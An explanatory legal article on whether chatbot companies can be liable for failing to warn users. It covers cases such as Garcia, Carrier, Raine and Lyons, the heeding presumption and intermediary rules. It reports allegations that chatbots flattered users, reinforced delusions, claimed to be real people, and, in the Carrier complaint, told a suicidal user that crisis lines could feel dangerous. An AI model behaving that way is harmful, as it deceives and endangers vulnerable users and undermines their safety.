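A chatbot company can be liable for failing to warn if it knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users would miss, it gave no adequate warning, and someone suffered an injury that a warning would have prevented. The last condition is usually the hardest to prove, because people often ignore warnings. No jury appears to have decided such a claim against a chatbot company yet. But in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman partly by failing to warn of their platforms' dangers.

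### What a plaintiff must prove

Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges often consult the American Law Institute's summaries of it, called Restatements. Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product "not reasonably safe".

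California's leading case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), concerned asbestos. The state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff suing over a failure to warn must show that the manufacturer knew of the risk, or that the best scientific knowledge available at the time would have revealed it.

Plaintiffs can sue for failure to warn under strict liability or negligence, and those suing OpenAI generally use both. Only a negligence claim requires them to show that the company was careless, meaning that a reasonable company would have warned users. A company that carefully weighed a small risk and decided not to mention it could therefore win on negligence and still lose on strict liability. For either claim, a California plaintiff must also show that ordinary users wouldn't have recognised the danger and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in causing the injury.

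The type of injury can weaken a claim. A death clearly counts, but courts have traditionally been cautious about emotional harm without physical injury. Someone whose only complaint is that they became dependent on a companion chatbot and saw less of their friends would probably have a weak claim, even though dependency is the danger New York's proposed banner would warn about.

### Is a chatbot a product?

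Strict liability applies only to products, so chatbot companies argue that they provide a service. The best-known ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked for months with Character.AI personas based on *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

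The judge treated Character.AI as a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Mealey's (2025), a legal news service, went further and reported that an AI chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law". An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, stopped short of the ruling and said the question remained open. The law firm Winston & Strawn gives a more accurate description than either.

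The judge treated the app's missing age checks, its human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content as matters of product design, and a persona's remarks about suicide as closer to ideas. But the judge added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so the distinction may not exclude many claims. A claim that the company should have warned about dependence fits the product category fairly well, because the human mannerisms allegedly help cause the dependence.

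A negligence claim can avoid the problem because it requires a duty of care, not a product. Under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control that risk must take precautions. The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test. In California, a judge in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) rejected strict product-liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims continue. Those claims led to the verdict against Meta and YouTube. A chatbot company could likewise be found liable for negligence even if the court rejects the product-liability claims against it.

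Garcia's case settled before any court reached the merits, so nobody tested her allegations at a trial.

### Which dangers did the company know about?

*Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in June 2026, shows how plaintiffs try to prove that a chatbot company knew of a risk. Kristie Carrier's daughter Alice, a 24-year-old in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. The complaint cites warnings from OpenAI's safety staff, the company's software for detecting users at risk, and a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that many people use ChatGPT as "a therapist, a life coach".

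It also describes an update to GPT-4o, the model Alice used, that OpenAI withdrew in late April 2025 because of "overly agreeable responses". This is good evidence that OpenAI knew about sycophancy by then, but weaker evidence that the company knew sycophancy could contribute to a suicide.

To be liable for failing to warn, a company must have known, or been able to know, about the particular risk. In a federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions until he killed his mother and then himself. Judge Richard Seeborg observed that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may not be the same as the risk of him harming his mother, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

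Some alleged dangers are hard to describe in advance. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had discussed philosophy with ChatGPT. His father says the conversations convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Few companies would have thought to warn users about discussing Aristotle, though a company could have warned that long conversations about suffering might harm a vulnerable teenager.

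A company can also cite the International AI Safety Report to argue that science hasn't established the danger. This argument helps the defence but isn't decisive. California doesn't require warnings about merely speculative risks, yet a risk can be knowable long before anyone has measured it. A company might therefore have a duty to warn users about a danger that is still too disputed for a state to require a warning label, although a lawsuit for failing to warn could also raise First Amendment objections.

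### When is a danger too obvious to mention?

Companies don't have to warn about obvious or widely known dangers. A kitchen knife maker, for example, needn't warn that the knife cuts. It is equally obvious to most users that a chatbot is an AI, and Carrier accepts in the complaint that Alice knew ChatGPT was not sentient. But Carrier calls it a hidden danger that Alice could come to depend on ChatGPT anyway.

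Children may be different. Garcia alleged that her son believed the characters were real, and that many of the characters insisted they were real people when asked.

Dependence doesn't seem to be an obvious danger yet, since few Americans in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues thought chatbots affected their relationships. But each new lawsuit, news report and warning law makes the danger better known, so someone who starts using a companion chatbot in 2028 may find it harder to claim ignorance than someone who started in 2023.

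The individual user's knowledge matters too. In Florida, a plaintiff who already understood the risks can't blame the injury on a missing warning. The people who discuss their own chatbot addiction on Reddit would therefore struggle to make this claim, at least for harm after they recognised the problem.

### What should the warning have said?

The main lawsuits differ in how precisely they describe the missing warning. *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 aged 16, includes failure-to-warn claims in both strict liability and negligence. Soelberg's estate makes both claims in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which its lawyers, Hagens Berman, summarise on their website.

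| Lawsuit | Danger the company allegedly left out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | The "inherent dangers of the app" | Settled |
| *Raine* | Dependence and harmful content, especially for minors | Pending |
| *Lyons* | "Misleading or false information" | Pending |
| *Carrier* | Dependence, "exposure to harmful content, safety-feature limitations, and special dangers to vulnerable users" | Pending |

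*Carrier* is the most specific. It says a careful company would also have given "explicit warnings against substituting GPT-4o for human relationships". This is close to advice a user could act on, unlike New York's proposed banner.

The Restatement has no formula for an adequate warning. Courts consider the warning's content, whether its audience could understand it, how forcefully it was worded and who was likely to use the product. A jury usually decides whether the warning was adequate.

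In *Lyons*, OpenAI could argue that its notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes already covers false information. The estate could reply that a man who thinks his family is spying on him needs to know that the chatbot may agree with his delusions. A jury could easily find that a notice written for people checking facts was inadequate for him.

The placement of a warning matters as well as its wording. If a company puts a warning on its website when most customers use a phone app, they could argue that it never warned them. If a company repeats a notice and its own records show that almost everyone dismisses it within a second, a plaintiff could use those records as evidence that the company knew the notice didn't work.

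The complaint in *Carrier* also alleges that some safety messages made matters worse, because ChatGPT's references to crisis lines gave a false impression of safety while it kept talking to people who were considering suicide.

### Warning people after they have signed up

A company may have to warn about a danger it discovers after selling the product. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)*, this duty arises if the company knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people affected and assume they don't know about it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on, and if the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Not every state accepts this duty, and some limit it.

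Those conditions are hard to meet for a ladder because the manufacturer rarely knows who owns it. A chatbot company has an account for almost every regular user and could message all of them within hours. It can also see, at least roughly, who is using the product dangerously.

OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update in a blog post on 29 April 2025, about nine weeks before Alice Carrier's death. People who only used the app might never have seen the post. A message inside ChatGPT could have told users that recent versions had been too agreeable and that they should reconsider any personal advice they had received. The message would have cost little, but whether the law required it is a separate question.

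Frequent updates also make it harder to distinguish warnings at the time of sale from later ones. If a court treated each new version as a new product, the ordinary duty to warn would apply again.

### Would a warning have made a difference?

To win, a plaintiff must usually show three things about causation: that the product contributed to the injury, that someone would have acted on an adequate warning, and that doing so would have prevented the injury. Each must be more likely than not. California's "substantial factor" test is worded more loosely, but a failure to warn generally doesn't meet it if the same harm would have happened even with a warning.

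Under a California law quoted in *Carrier*, a company that developed an AI can't escape liability by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that a warning would have changed nothing.

In Garcia's case against Character.AI, the defence lawyers pointed out that she hadn't claimed to monitor her son's technology or to read the warnings that came with software. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that, in Florida, a plaintiff who doesn't read a product's label can't blame the injury on what the label left out. But it found no legal authority requiring plaintiffs to allege a history of following warnings. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger.

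At a trial, Sewell's mother would have needed evidence that a warning would have made a difference, and her account contained some. Sewell's parents took him to a therapist when his mood and schoolwork declined. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year. Parents who took these steps would probably have acted on a specific warning about the app.

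The last step is less certain, because Sewell found the phone five days later and used it to contact the chatbot. A warning when he first downloaded the app, ten months earlier, would have been much more likely to work than one in his final week.

The argument in *Carrier* is less detailed. The complaint alleges that adequate warnings would have let Alice make "an informed decision" and prevented her "dangerous reliance" on ChatGPT. It doesn't specify what she would have done differently. A complaint may not need that much detail, but a jury would want it.

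### The heeding presumption

In some states, courts presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning. This heeding presumption helps plaintiffs, because the company must then produce evidence that this particular user would have ignored the warning, for example because they had ignored similar ones before.

The idea came from a rule that helped sellers. A comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) said that a seller who gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it. Courts reasoned that injured people who got no warning should benefit from the same assumption.

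New Jersey and Texas are among the states that use the presumption. The supreme courts of Alabama, Montana and South Dakota have rejected it, and a Connecticut statute makes plaintiffs prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. California's appeals courts haven't adopted it, and federal judges applying California law have generally refused to use it. California's position matters for chatbots because most of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are there.

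The presumption describes people's behaviour poorly, as the studies of alcohol labels and flattery banners suggest. Montana's Supreme Court rejected it partly for this reason, observing that warnings are everywhere and people often don't read or follow them.

New Jersey's Supreme Court knew about this weakness when it adopted the presumption in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), another asbestos case. It relied mainly on policy, reasoning that the presumption encourages manufacturers to warn and spares plaintiffs from speculating about what they would have done. This defence is reasonable because the company created the uncertainty by failing to warn, and the person who could best explain how they would have reacted may be dead.

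But the presumption can produce large errors, and so can its absence. In the earlier example, 100 harmed users each lost $50,000. Suppose a warning would have saved 20 of them, but nobody can tell which. The company's failure to warn then cost users $1 million in total. The table assumes that the users can prove everything else.

| Rule | Users who win | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each user must prove they would have heeded the warning, with only the 20% figure as evidence | 0 | $0 |
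| The court presumes heeding, and the company can't rebut it | 100 | $5 million |
| Each user receives 20% of their loss | 100 | $1 million |

Under the third rule, the company's total payments equal the loss its failure to warn caused. Under the presumption, it would pay 100 times that loss if a warning would have saved only one in every 100 harmed users. Some states use a rule similar to the third when a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, but courts rarely apply it elsewhere.

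Real cases also have evidence about the individual. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how strong it needs to be:

new odds = starting odds × (how common the evidence is among people who would heed a warning / how common it is among people who wouldn't)

A 20% chance that the user would have heeded a warning means odds of 1 to 4. To make heeding more likely than not, the evidence must be more than four times as common among people who would heed a warning as among people who wouldn't. Proof that the user had once deleted a gambling app after reading about addiction might be enough. A relative's testimony that the user "would have listened" probably isn't, because most grieving relatives would say so either way. If the starting chance is 1%, the evidence must be more than 99 times as common.

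### A user who was already dependent

A user's dependence on a chatbot makes it harder to prove that a warning would have worked, because the company can argue that no warning would have stopped them. American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, but only after the plaintiff has proved causation.

The date of the missing warning therefore matters. The table uses the history in *Carrier*, and its last two columns are estimates of how strong each argument would be.

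| Date | What the complaint describes | Evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger | Chance that a warning would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Alice asks about computers and games consoles | Weak | Uncertain, because she had little to give up but no reason to think it applied to her |
| March 2024 | She confides that she is lonely and wants to die | Limited | Probably the best |
| Late April 2025 | She relies on GPT-4o for support, and OpenAI withdraws the update | Much stronger | Lower |
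| June 2025 | She tells GPT-4o that she is considering suicide | Strongest, because it includes her own messages | Low without help from another person |

The longer a company waits to warn users, the easier it is to prove that it knew of the danger, but the harder it is to prove that a warning would have worked. The best evidence for plaintiffs would be documents showing that the company understood the risk before the user became attached to the chatbot.

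In *Carrier*, OpenAI could also argue that Alice's reliance on ChatGPT began with a version that nobody claims was defective. She started confiding in it two months before GPT-4o came out, and the complaint says that the earlier replies were appropriate.

Her lawyers could respond that a warning could have helped without ending the relationship, by making her doubt a particular reply or leading her to tell her family how much she was using ChatGPT. Both are easier than giving up something she saw as a close confidant.

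Chat records give both sides unusually detailed evidence. In most product cases, nobody can know how the victim reacted to earlier warnings. The *Carrier* complaint says that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in 18 months. OpenAI could point out that she received several crisis referrals and said she didn't want to call a hotline. But according to the complaint, GPT-4o agreed with her and told her that crisis lines could "feel downright dangerous". A company can hardly blame a user for ignoring safety advice if its own product persuaded her not to follow it.

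Companies also take a risk when they argue that attached users never heed warnings. If that is true, a warning can't make the product safe for those users, which strengthens the claim that the company should have designed it differently.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The jury that has come closest to these questions heard a 20-year-old woman's claims against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. On 25 March 2026 the jury found for her, answering "Yes" to every question about negligence and failure to warn, by ten votes to two on each, according to Good Morning America (2026).

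On the verdict form, jurors had to answer whether each company had failed to warn adequately of the danger, whether a reasonable platform designer would have warned, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. The jury therefore decided that warnings would have mattered to a plaintiff who said she was addicted.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

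The verdict shows that a California plaintiff can persuade a jury on causation, but jurors don't give reasons, so it is unclear what persuaded this jury. It also found the companies negligent in other ways, and may have been so troubled by the platforms' design that it spent little time on what a warning would have achieved. The plaintiff could also testify about her own life, testimony that the families of people who died cannot replace.

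### Where the chatbot lawsuits stand

None of the chatbot rulings described here is a finding of liability. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a judge who refuses to dismiss it decides only that the case can continue.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's article about the Habib family (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a suit by Allan Brooks, whose conversations with ChatGPT Adler analysed. Coordination lets one judge handle similar cases efficiently, but it doesn't indicate who should win. In *Raine*, the court had not decided duty, defect or causation when the Mondaq article appeared.

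In the April 2026 *Lyons* ruling, Judge Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal case. OpenAI had asked him to do so because the mother's estate was already suing in state court, but he found that the state case might not resolve everything in the federal one. He didn't decide whether OpenAI should have warned Soelberg about anything, so the ruling was narrower than its headlines suggested.

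OpenAI is also fighting a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's argument about warnings is stronger here than in the suicide cases, because a notice about the risks of chatbots is unlikely to deter someone who intends to kill.

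State governments are trying a different approach. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). States that sue over deceptive claims usually don't have to prove that a particular person would have heeded a warning, which is the hardest part of a private case. They can also win far more money. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for consumer-protection violations (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media Platform Liability*, 2026). That is more than 60 times what the young woman in Los Angeles won.

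## Could a warning to a doctor, parent or school replace a warning to the user?

For most AI companions, a warning to someone else could not replace a warning to the user. American law lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, largely because the doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug. Someone who downloads a companion usually has nobody making that kind of decision for them. A warning to a third party is more likely to be enough when a clinician prescribes a chatbot, or when one business sells an AI model to another. But no court appears to have ruled on either arrangement for a companion.

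### The learned-intermediary rule

Under the learned-intermediary rule, a company that makes prescription drugs or medical devices meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber. If the doctor doesn't pass the warning on, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but not the company.

The name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeals court decision about a brand of chloroquine that doctors prescribed for arthritis. Cornish took it every day for about four years and permanently lost part of her sight. The drug damages the retina in a small share of patients, and nobody could predict which ones. The manufacturer argued that it had no duty to warn about such a rare sensitivity. It cited cases about ordinary shop products, where courts had thought a label would be useless because most buyers with an allergy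 don't know they have it.

The court replied that a prescription drug is different, because the doctor is "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them, which works especially well when an injury develops slowly. The company had added the risk to its product cards in 1960, but the jury could have found that doctors didn't regularly consult them. The company didn't write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. Cornish won $80,000 in the case, which gave the learned intermediary rule its name.

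Dependence on a companion chatbot also develops slowly, and Suh and colleagues found that most personal characteristics don't predict who will have problems. The court's argument for warning someone who can watch the user therefore applies well to this danger, but it is difficult to find that person.

Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third)* gives the modern version of the rule. A manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to prescribers and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If it knows or has reason to know that they won't be in that position, it must warn the patient.

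Justice Groban (2024) gave the California Supreme Court's reasons for the rule in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. Doctors can understand technical information, relate it to a particular patient and compare the alternatives. Patients who got the same information on their own might refuse a treatment that could save their lives. Critics of the boxed warning on antidepressants have a similar fear.

### When patients must get their own warning

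Courts have made exceptions where the doctor has a smaller role. In March 1963 Glynn Davis took a polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in Montana and caught polio. Judge Merrill (1968), in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc*, held that the manufacturer had to make sure a warning reached people like Davis, because no doctor had weighed each person's risk.

Massachusetts made an exception for the contraceptive pill in *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985). Carole MacDonald had a stroke after taking the pill for about three years. The information she received mentioned dangerous blood clots but didn't use the word "stroke". The state's highest court reasoned that healthy women often choose the pill themselves and may see the prescriber only once a year, so the manufacturer had to warn them directly.

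Courts disagree about whether warning doctors is enough when a drug company also advertises to patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court considered Norplant, a contraceptive implant that its maker had promoted to women on television and in magazines. The court held that a company that advertises to patients can't rely only on a warning to their doctors, although following federal advertising rules creates a presumption that it has warned patients adequately. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court declined to make an advertising exception for a patient who had watched a promotional video about her drug at a clinic after her doctors had prescribed it.

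*Himes* concerned what a patient must prove when a manufacturer fails to warn the doctor. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression, which passes an electric current through the head to cause a seizure. She said she had heard only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage. Her doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning, and the manufacturer argued that this ended her case.

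The court disagreed. Himes could still prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning, and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's advice. Her own belief in hindsight about what she would have done didn't settle the question.

The court didn't decide whether a patient could prove causation in other ways. This could matter for a prescribed chatbot, because a patient given a good warning about dependence might still use it, but use it less or ask a relative to watch for changes.

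### A companion that the user downloads

Legal scholars have begun to apply the rule to chatbots, mainly those that give medical advice. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that the rule may still protect the developer when AI advises a doctor, but that its basis "falls away" when AI advises a patient directly, because no clinician stands between the developer and the patient.

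The same reasoning should apply to companion chatbots. A lonely adult can download one without anybody assessing them beforehand or checking on them later, so the company can't plausibly say it left the warning to someone else.

Even users who have a doctor may not mention their AI companion. Etkin and Joralemon cite a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors in which 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. They suggest that doctors ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about symptoms or medicines. A similar question about companions might have helped Sewell Setzer's therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI.

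Courts in the drug cases also assumed that a manufacturer would struggle to reach patients. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that this assumption doesn't hold for generative AI, even in a clinic, because developers deliver it like any other software. The assumption is even weaker for a companion chatbot, which can message the user at any time.

Warning only doctors could help fewer people than warning users, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people use a companion chatbot, and an on-screen warning leads 2% of them, or 200 people, to make a helpful change. Suppose also that half of doctors read a warning sent to them, 40% of those raise it with the patient, and 30% of those patients make the change. The warning to doctors would then lead 6% of the patients it covers to change, three times the on-screen rate. But if only one user in 20 has a doctor who knows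 about the chatbot, it would help just 30 people. It would help more people than the on-screen warning only if more than a third of users had such a doctor. A company could also send both warnings.

The table compares this situation with some harder ones. The entries are judgements about typical arrangements, not legal rulings.

| Arrangement | Who else could get the warning | Could they judge this user's risk? | Could they stop the use? |
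|---|---|---|---|
| An adult downloads a companion | Usually nobody | No | No |
| A therapist suggests an app that anyone can download | The therapist | Yes, if the user is open about it | No |
| A doctor prescribes a chatbot | The doctor | Yes, especially with data on use | Yes, by ending the prescription |
| A company builds a companion on another company's model | The company that builds it | Partly, from its own records | Yes |
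| A school or employer supplies a chatbot | An administrator | Rarely | Only on accounts it controls |
| A parent controls a child's account | The parent | Partly | Only on that account |

### A chatbot that a clinician recommends or prescribes

A therapist's recommendation probably isn't enough to bring a companion under the rule. Section 6 of the *Restatement (Third)* covers drugs and devices that companies may lawfully supply only on a prescription. A therapist who suggests a companion from an app store may know the patient well, but can't control or withdraw the supply. The company may not know that a therapist is involved.

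A prescribed chatbot is the closest match. In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how one might work, using the hypothetical case of an adult with major depression who has refused therapy but is willing to use a chatbot at home.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted a clinician to evaluate such a patient before prescribing the chatbot. They also said the patient and clinician should have a plan in case symptoms got worse, and the prescriber should be able to see how the patient was using the chatbot. These conditions would give the doctor the knowledge and control that the learned-intermediary rule assumes.

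The advisers still wanted users to get warnings. They recommended a label that covered overuse and crisis help, and a clear statement that the chatbot isn't a human therapist. That is sensible, because a doctor who sees a patient once a month can't notice a bad night between appointments. The software may also change in that time. OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update within days, so a letter warning prescribers about it could have arrived after it was gone.

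Some speakers doubted that warnings would be enough. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association saying that people often ignore frequent alerts. Committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone can't stop people from trusting a machine too much, and that regulators may need to limit what these systems do. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, thought that patients who avoid therapy, like the FDA's hypothetical patient, were unlikely to heed warnings.

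The committee was more worried about versions that people could buy without a prescription. It thought over-the-counter use might be acceptable for mild depression in people who already had a diagnosis, if there was strong evidence of safety. It considered a chatbot that diagnosed and treated depression without a clinician much more dangerous, and one that did this for several conditions the most dangerous. Law360 reported that the committee sat in silence when FDA staff asked about prescribing a chatbot to depressed children. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, then said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

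None of this advice directly covers ordinary companion chatbots. Bhatt limited the meeting to devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental-health conditions. Sneha Dave, who runs Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate companions as medical devices too, because many young people with chronic illnesses use them for support. Without that change, a company that sells companionship rather than treatment will usually have no prescriber to warn.

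At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition. By September 2026 the total had reached 1,614, and still none did, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from an app company.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI in general. The agency proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A therapy chatbot that talks to a suicidal patient at home would probably score high on both. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

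A doctor who is formally in charge may also do little checking in practice. Xu describes an invented clinic whose chatbot assesses patients' suicide risk, and whose staff review its assessments only above a certain risk level. They have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" results. The chatbot wrongly rates one patient as low-risk, citing a screening tool that doesn't exist, and the patient dies by suicide. If the developer had known that doctors almost never checked these results, a plaintiff could argue under section 6(d) that the doctors weren't in a position to reduce the risk. No court has tested that argument in a chatbot case.

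### A model sold to the company that builds the companion

Many companion chatbots run on a model that another company supplies. The supplier might tell its business customer about sycophancy or dependence and expect that customer to warn users. The relevant law is the sophisticated-intermediary rule, which doesn't require the intermediary to be a doctor.

California's version comes from an asbestos case, *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016). Special Electric had arranged sales of asbestos to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. William Webb handled Johns-Manville's pipes in the 1970s, when they had no warning label, and later developed a fatal cancer. A jury held Special Electric 18% responsible and Johns-Manville 49%. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, but the California Supreme Court found enough evidence to support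 it.

Johns-Manville had known about the dangers of asbestos since the 1930s, but its knowledge didn't automatically protect the supplier. To use this defence, a supplier must prove two things:

1. It adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was so expert that it was or should have been aware of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

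Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could effectively warn users itself. In an earlier case the court discussed, a ski binding manufacturer had told a rental shop that some boots were incompatible with its bindings. This warning was enough because the shop could identify and treat the boots, while the manufacturer had no practical way to warn each skier.

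A model supplier has a similar problem if its customer controls the app and holds the user accounts, and this helps its defence. But the court also noted that a buyer may have a financial reason to omit a warning that would make its product less attractive. A companion company has that reason if it earns more when users keep chatting. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, argues that companies design companions to increase engagement and dependency, and proposes holding the companies liable under product law.

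A cautious supplier could therefore require a user warning in its contract and check the finished app. If the supplier learned that the customer had removed the warning and took no action, its reliance on that customer would be much harder to defend. These are inferences from *Webb*, which concerned a raw material, not software.

The model's supplier might also rely on the component-parts rule, which generally protects the maker of a sound part from liability for defects in someone else's finished product. If the companion company instructs the model to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, the supplier could reasonably blame that company. Its defence would be weaker if the model flattered delusional users before anyone customised it, because the part itself might then be defective. The supplier could also lose protection if it helped build the companion and that work caused the defect.

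### Schools and employers

A school that gives students a chatbot can limit when they use it and teach them about the risks, but teachers rarely know which students confide in it at home. The company would have the strongest case for relying on the school to warn students if the chatbot ran only in supervised lessons. If students can also log in at home, the company can warn them more reliably than the school can, which weakens any defence based on *Webb*.

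A trained school counsellor might come closer to a learned intermediary. Some courts, including a Texas appeals court in *Wyeth-Ayerst v. Medrano* (2000), have applied the rule to nurses who give vaccines. However, those nurses worked with a prescription product, and a counsellor who only knows that students have chatbot accounts doesn't control a prescription.

The law on employers is less settled. The court in *Webb* expressly left open how the sophisticated-intermediary rule applies to a customer's own employees. An employer can block a workplace assistant, but employees may not want their employer to know that they discuss a divorce, for example, with it. A warning to the personnel department would therefore be a poor substitute for one the employee could read in private.

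Letting a company warn only the institution could also leave an injured user with less compensation. Many states limit lawsuits against public schools, and workers' compensation laws generally limit lawsuits against employers. If the institution failed to pass on the warning, the user might not be able to recover the full loss from anyone.

### A child's account under parental controls

Like prescribers, parents know the child, can refuse access and may notice changes in sleep or mood. But they usually lack clinical training, and no court appears to have treated a parent as a learned intermediary for a chatbot.

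Under a more flexible approach, courts would use the factors in *Webb* to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the parent. For a seven-year-old, a warning to the parent would be more useful than one to the child, who can't judge a risk of dependence. A 16-year-old can understand a warning, often uses the chatbot in private and may have an account the parent doesn't know about, so the company should warn both the teenager and the parent.

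The FDA's advisers thought educating both patient and family may be particularly important when the patient is a minor. They also noted that a chatbot could help a young person whose parents resist therapy. For that child, a general notice to parents about dependence would be safer than an alert that revealed what the child had said.

A warning to parents also needs to come with working controls. In lawsuits against social media platforms, plaintiffs have treated missing parental controls as a design fault, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). A company that warns parents about long night-time conversations but gives them no way to set a bedtime leaves them responsible for a danger they can't easily control.

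## How far does a warning protect the company that gives it?

A clear warning can defeat most claims that a company kept quiet about a danger, and it can shift some of the blame for an injury onto the user. It usually won't excuse a company that could easily have made the product safer. Congress can make a warning much more protective by barring claims under state law that the company should have given a different one, as it partly did for cigarettes. It doesn't appear to have done this for chatbots.

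### What changes in court

Suppose a company prominently warns every new user of its AI companion that the product can make people dependent. A user who becomes dependent could still sue for failure to warn, but would have to prove that the warning was inadequate, which is harder than proving that there wasn't one. The protection is also limited to the danger the warning names, so a warning about dependence would help the company very little if the chatbot had encouraged someone's delusions.

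A warning also makes it easier to blame the user. Most states reduce a plaintiff's damages in proportion to their own fault. If a user lost $5 million and a jury held them 80% responsible, a California court would award $1 million, but a New Jersey court would award nothing because the state bars claims by anyone more at fault than the defendant.

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), a jury found that the cigarette maker Liggett had breached its duty to warn before 1966. But the jury also found that she had voluntarily and unreasonably faced a known danger and was 80% responsible, so her estate received no damages. Jurors may therefore blame a customer for most of the harm even when they think the company should have warned her.

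In some states, a user who knowingly accepts a danger can lose the whole case. The company must show that this particular user understood the danger and freely chose to accept it. That gives companies a reason to make people tap "I understand" before they chat, because the tap creates a record for the company's lawyers whether or not the user read the text. That record would be weaker evidence against a child, because courts generally compare a child's behaviour with that of a reasonable child of the same age and experience.

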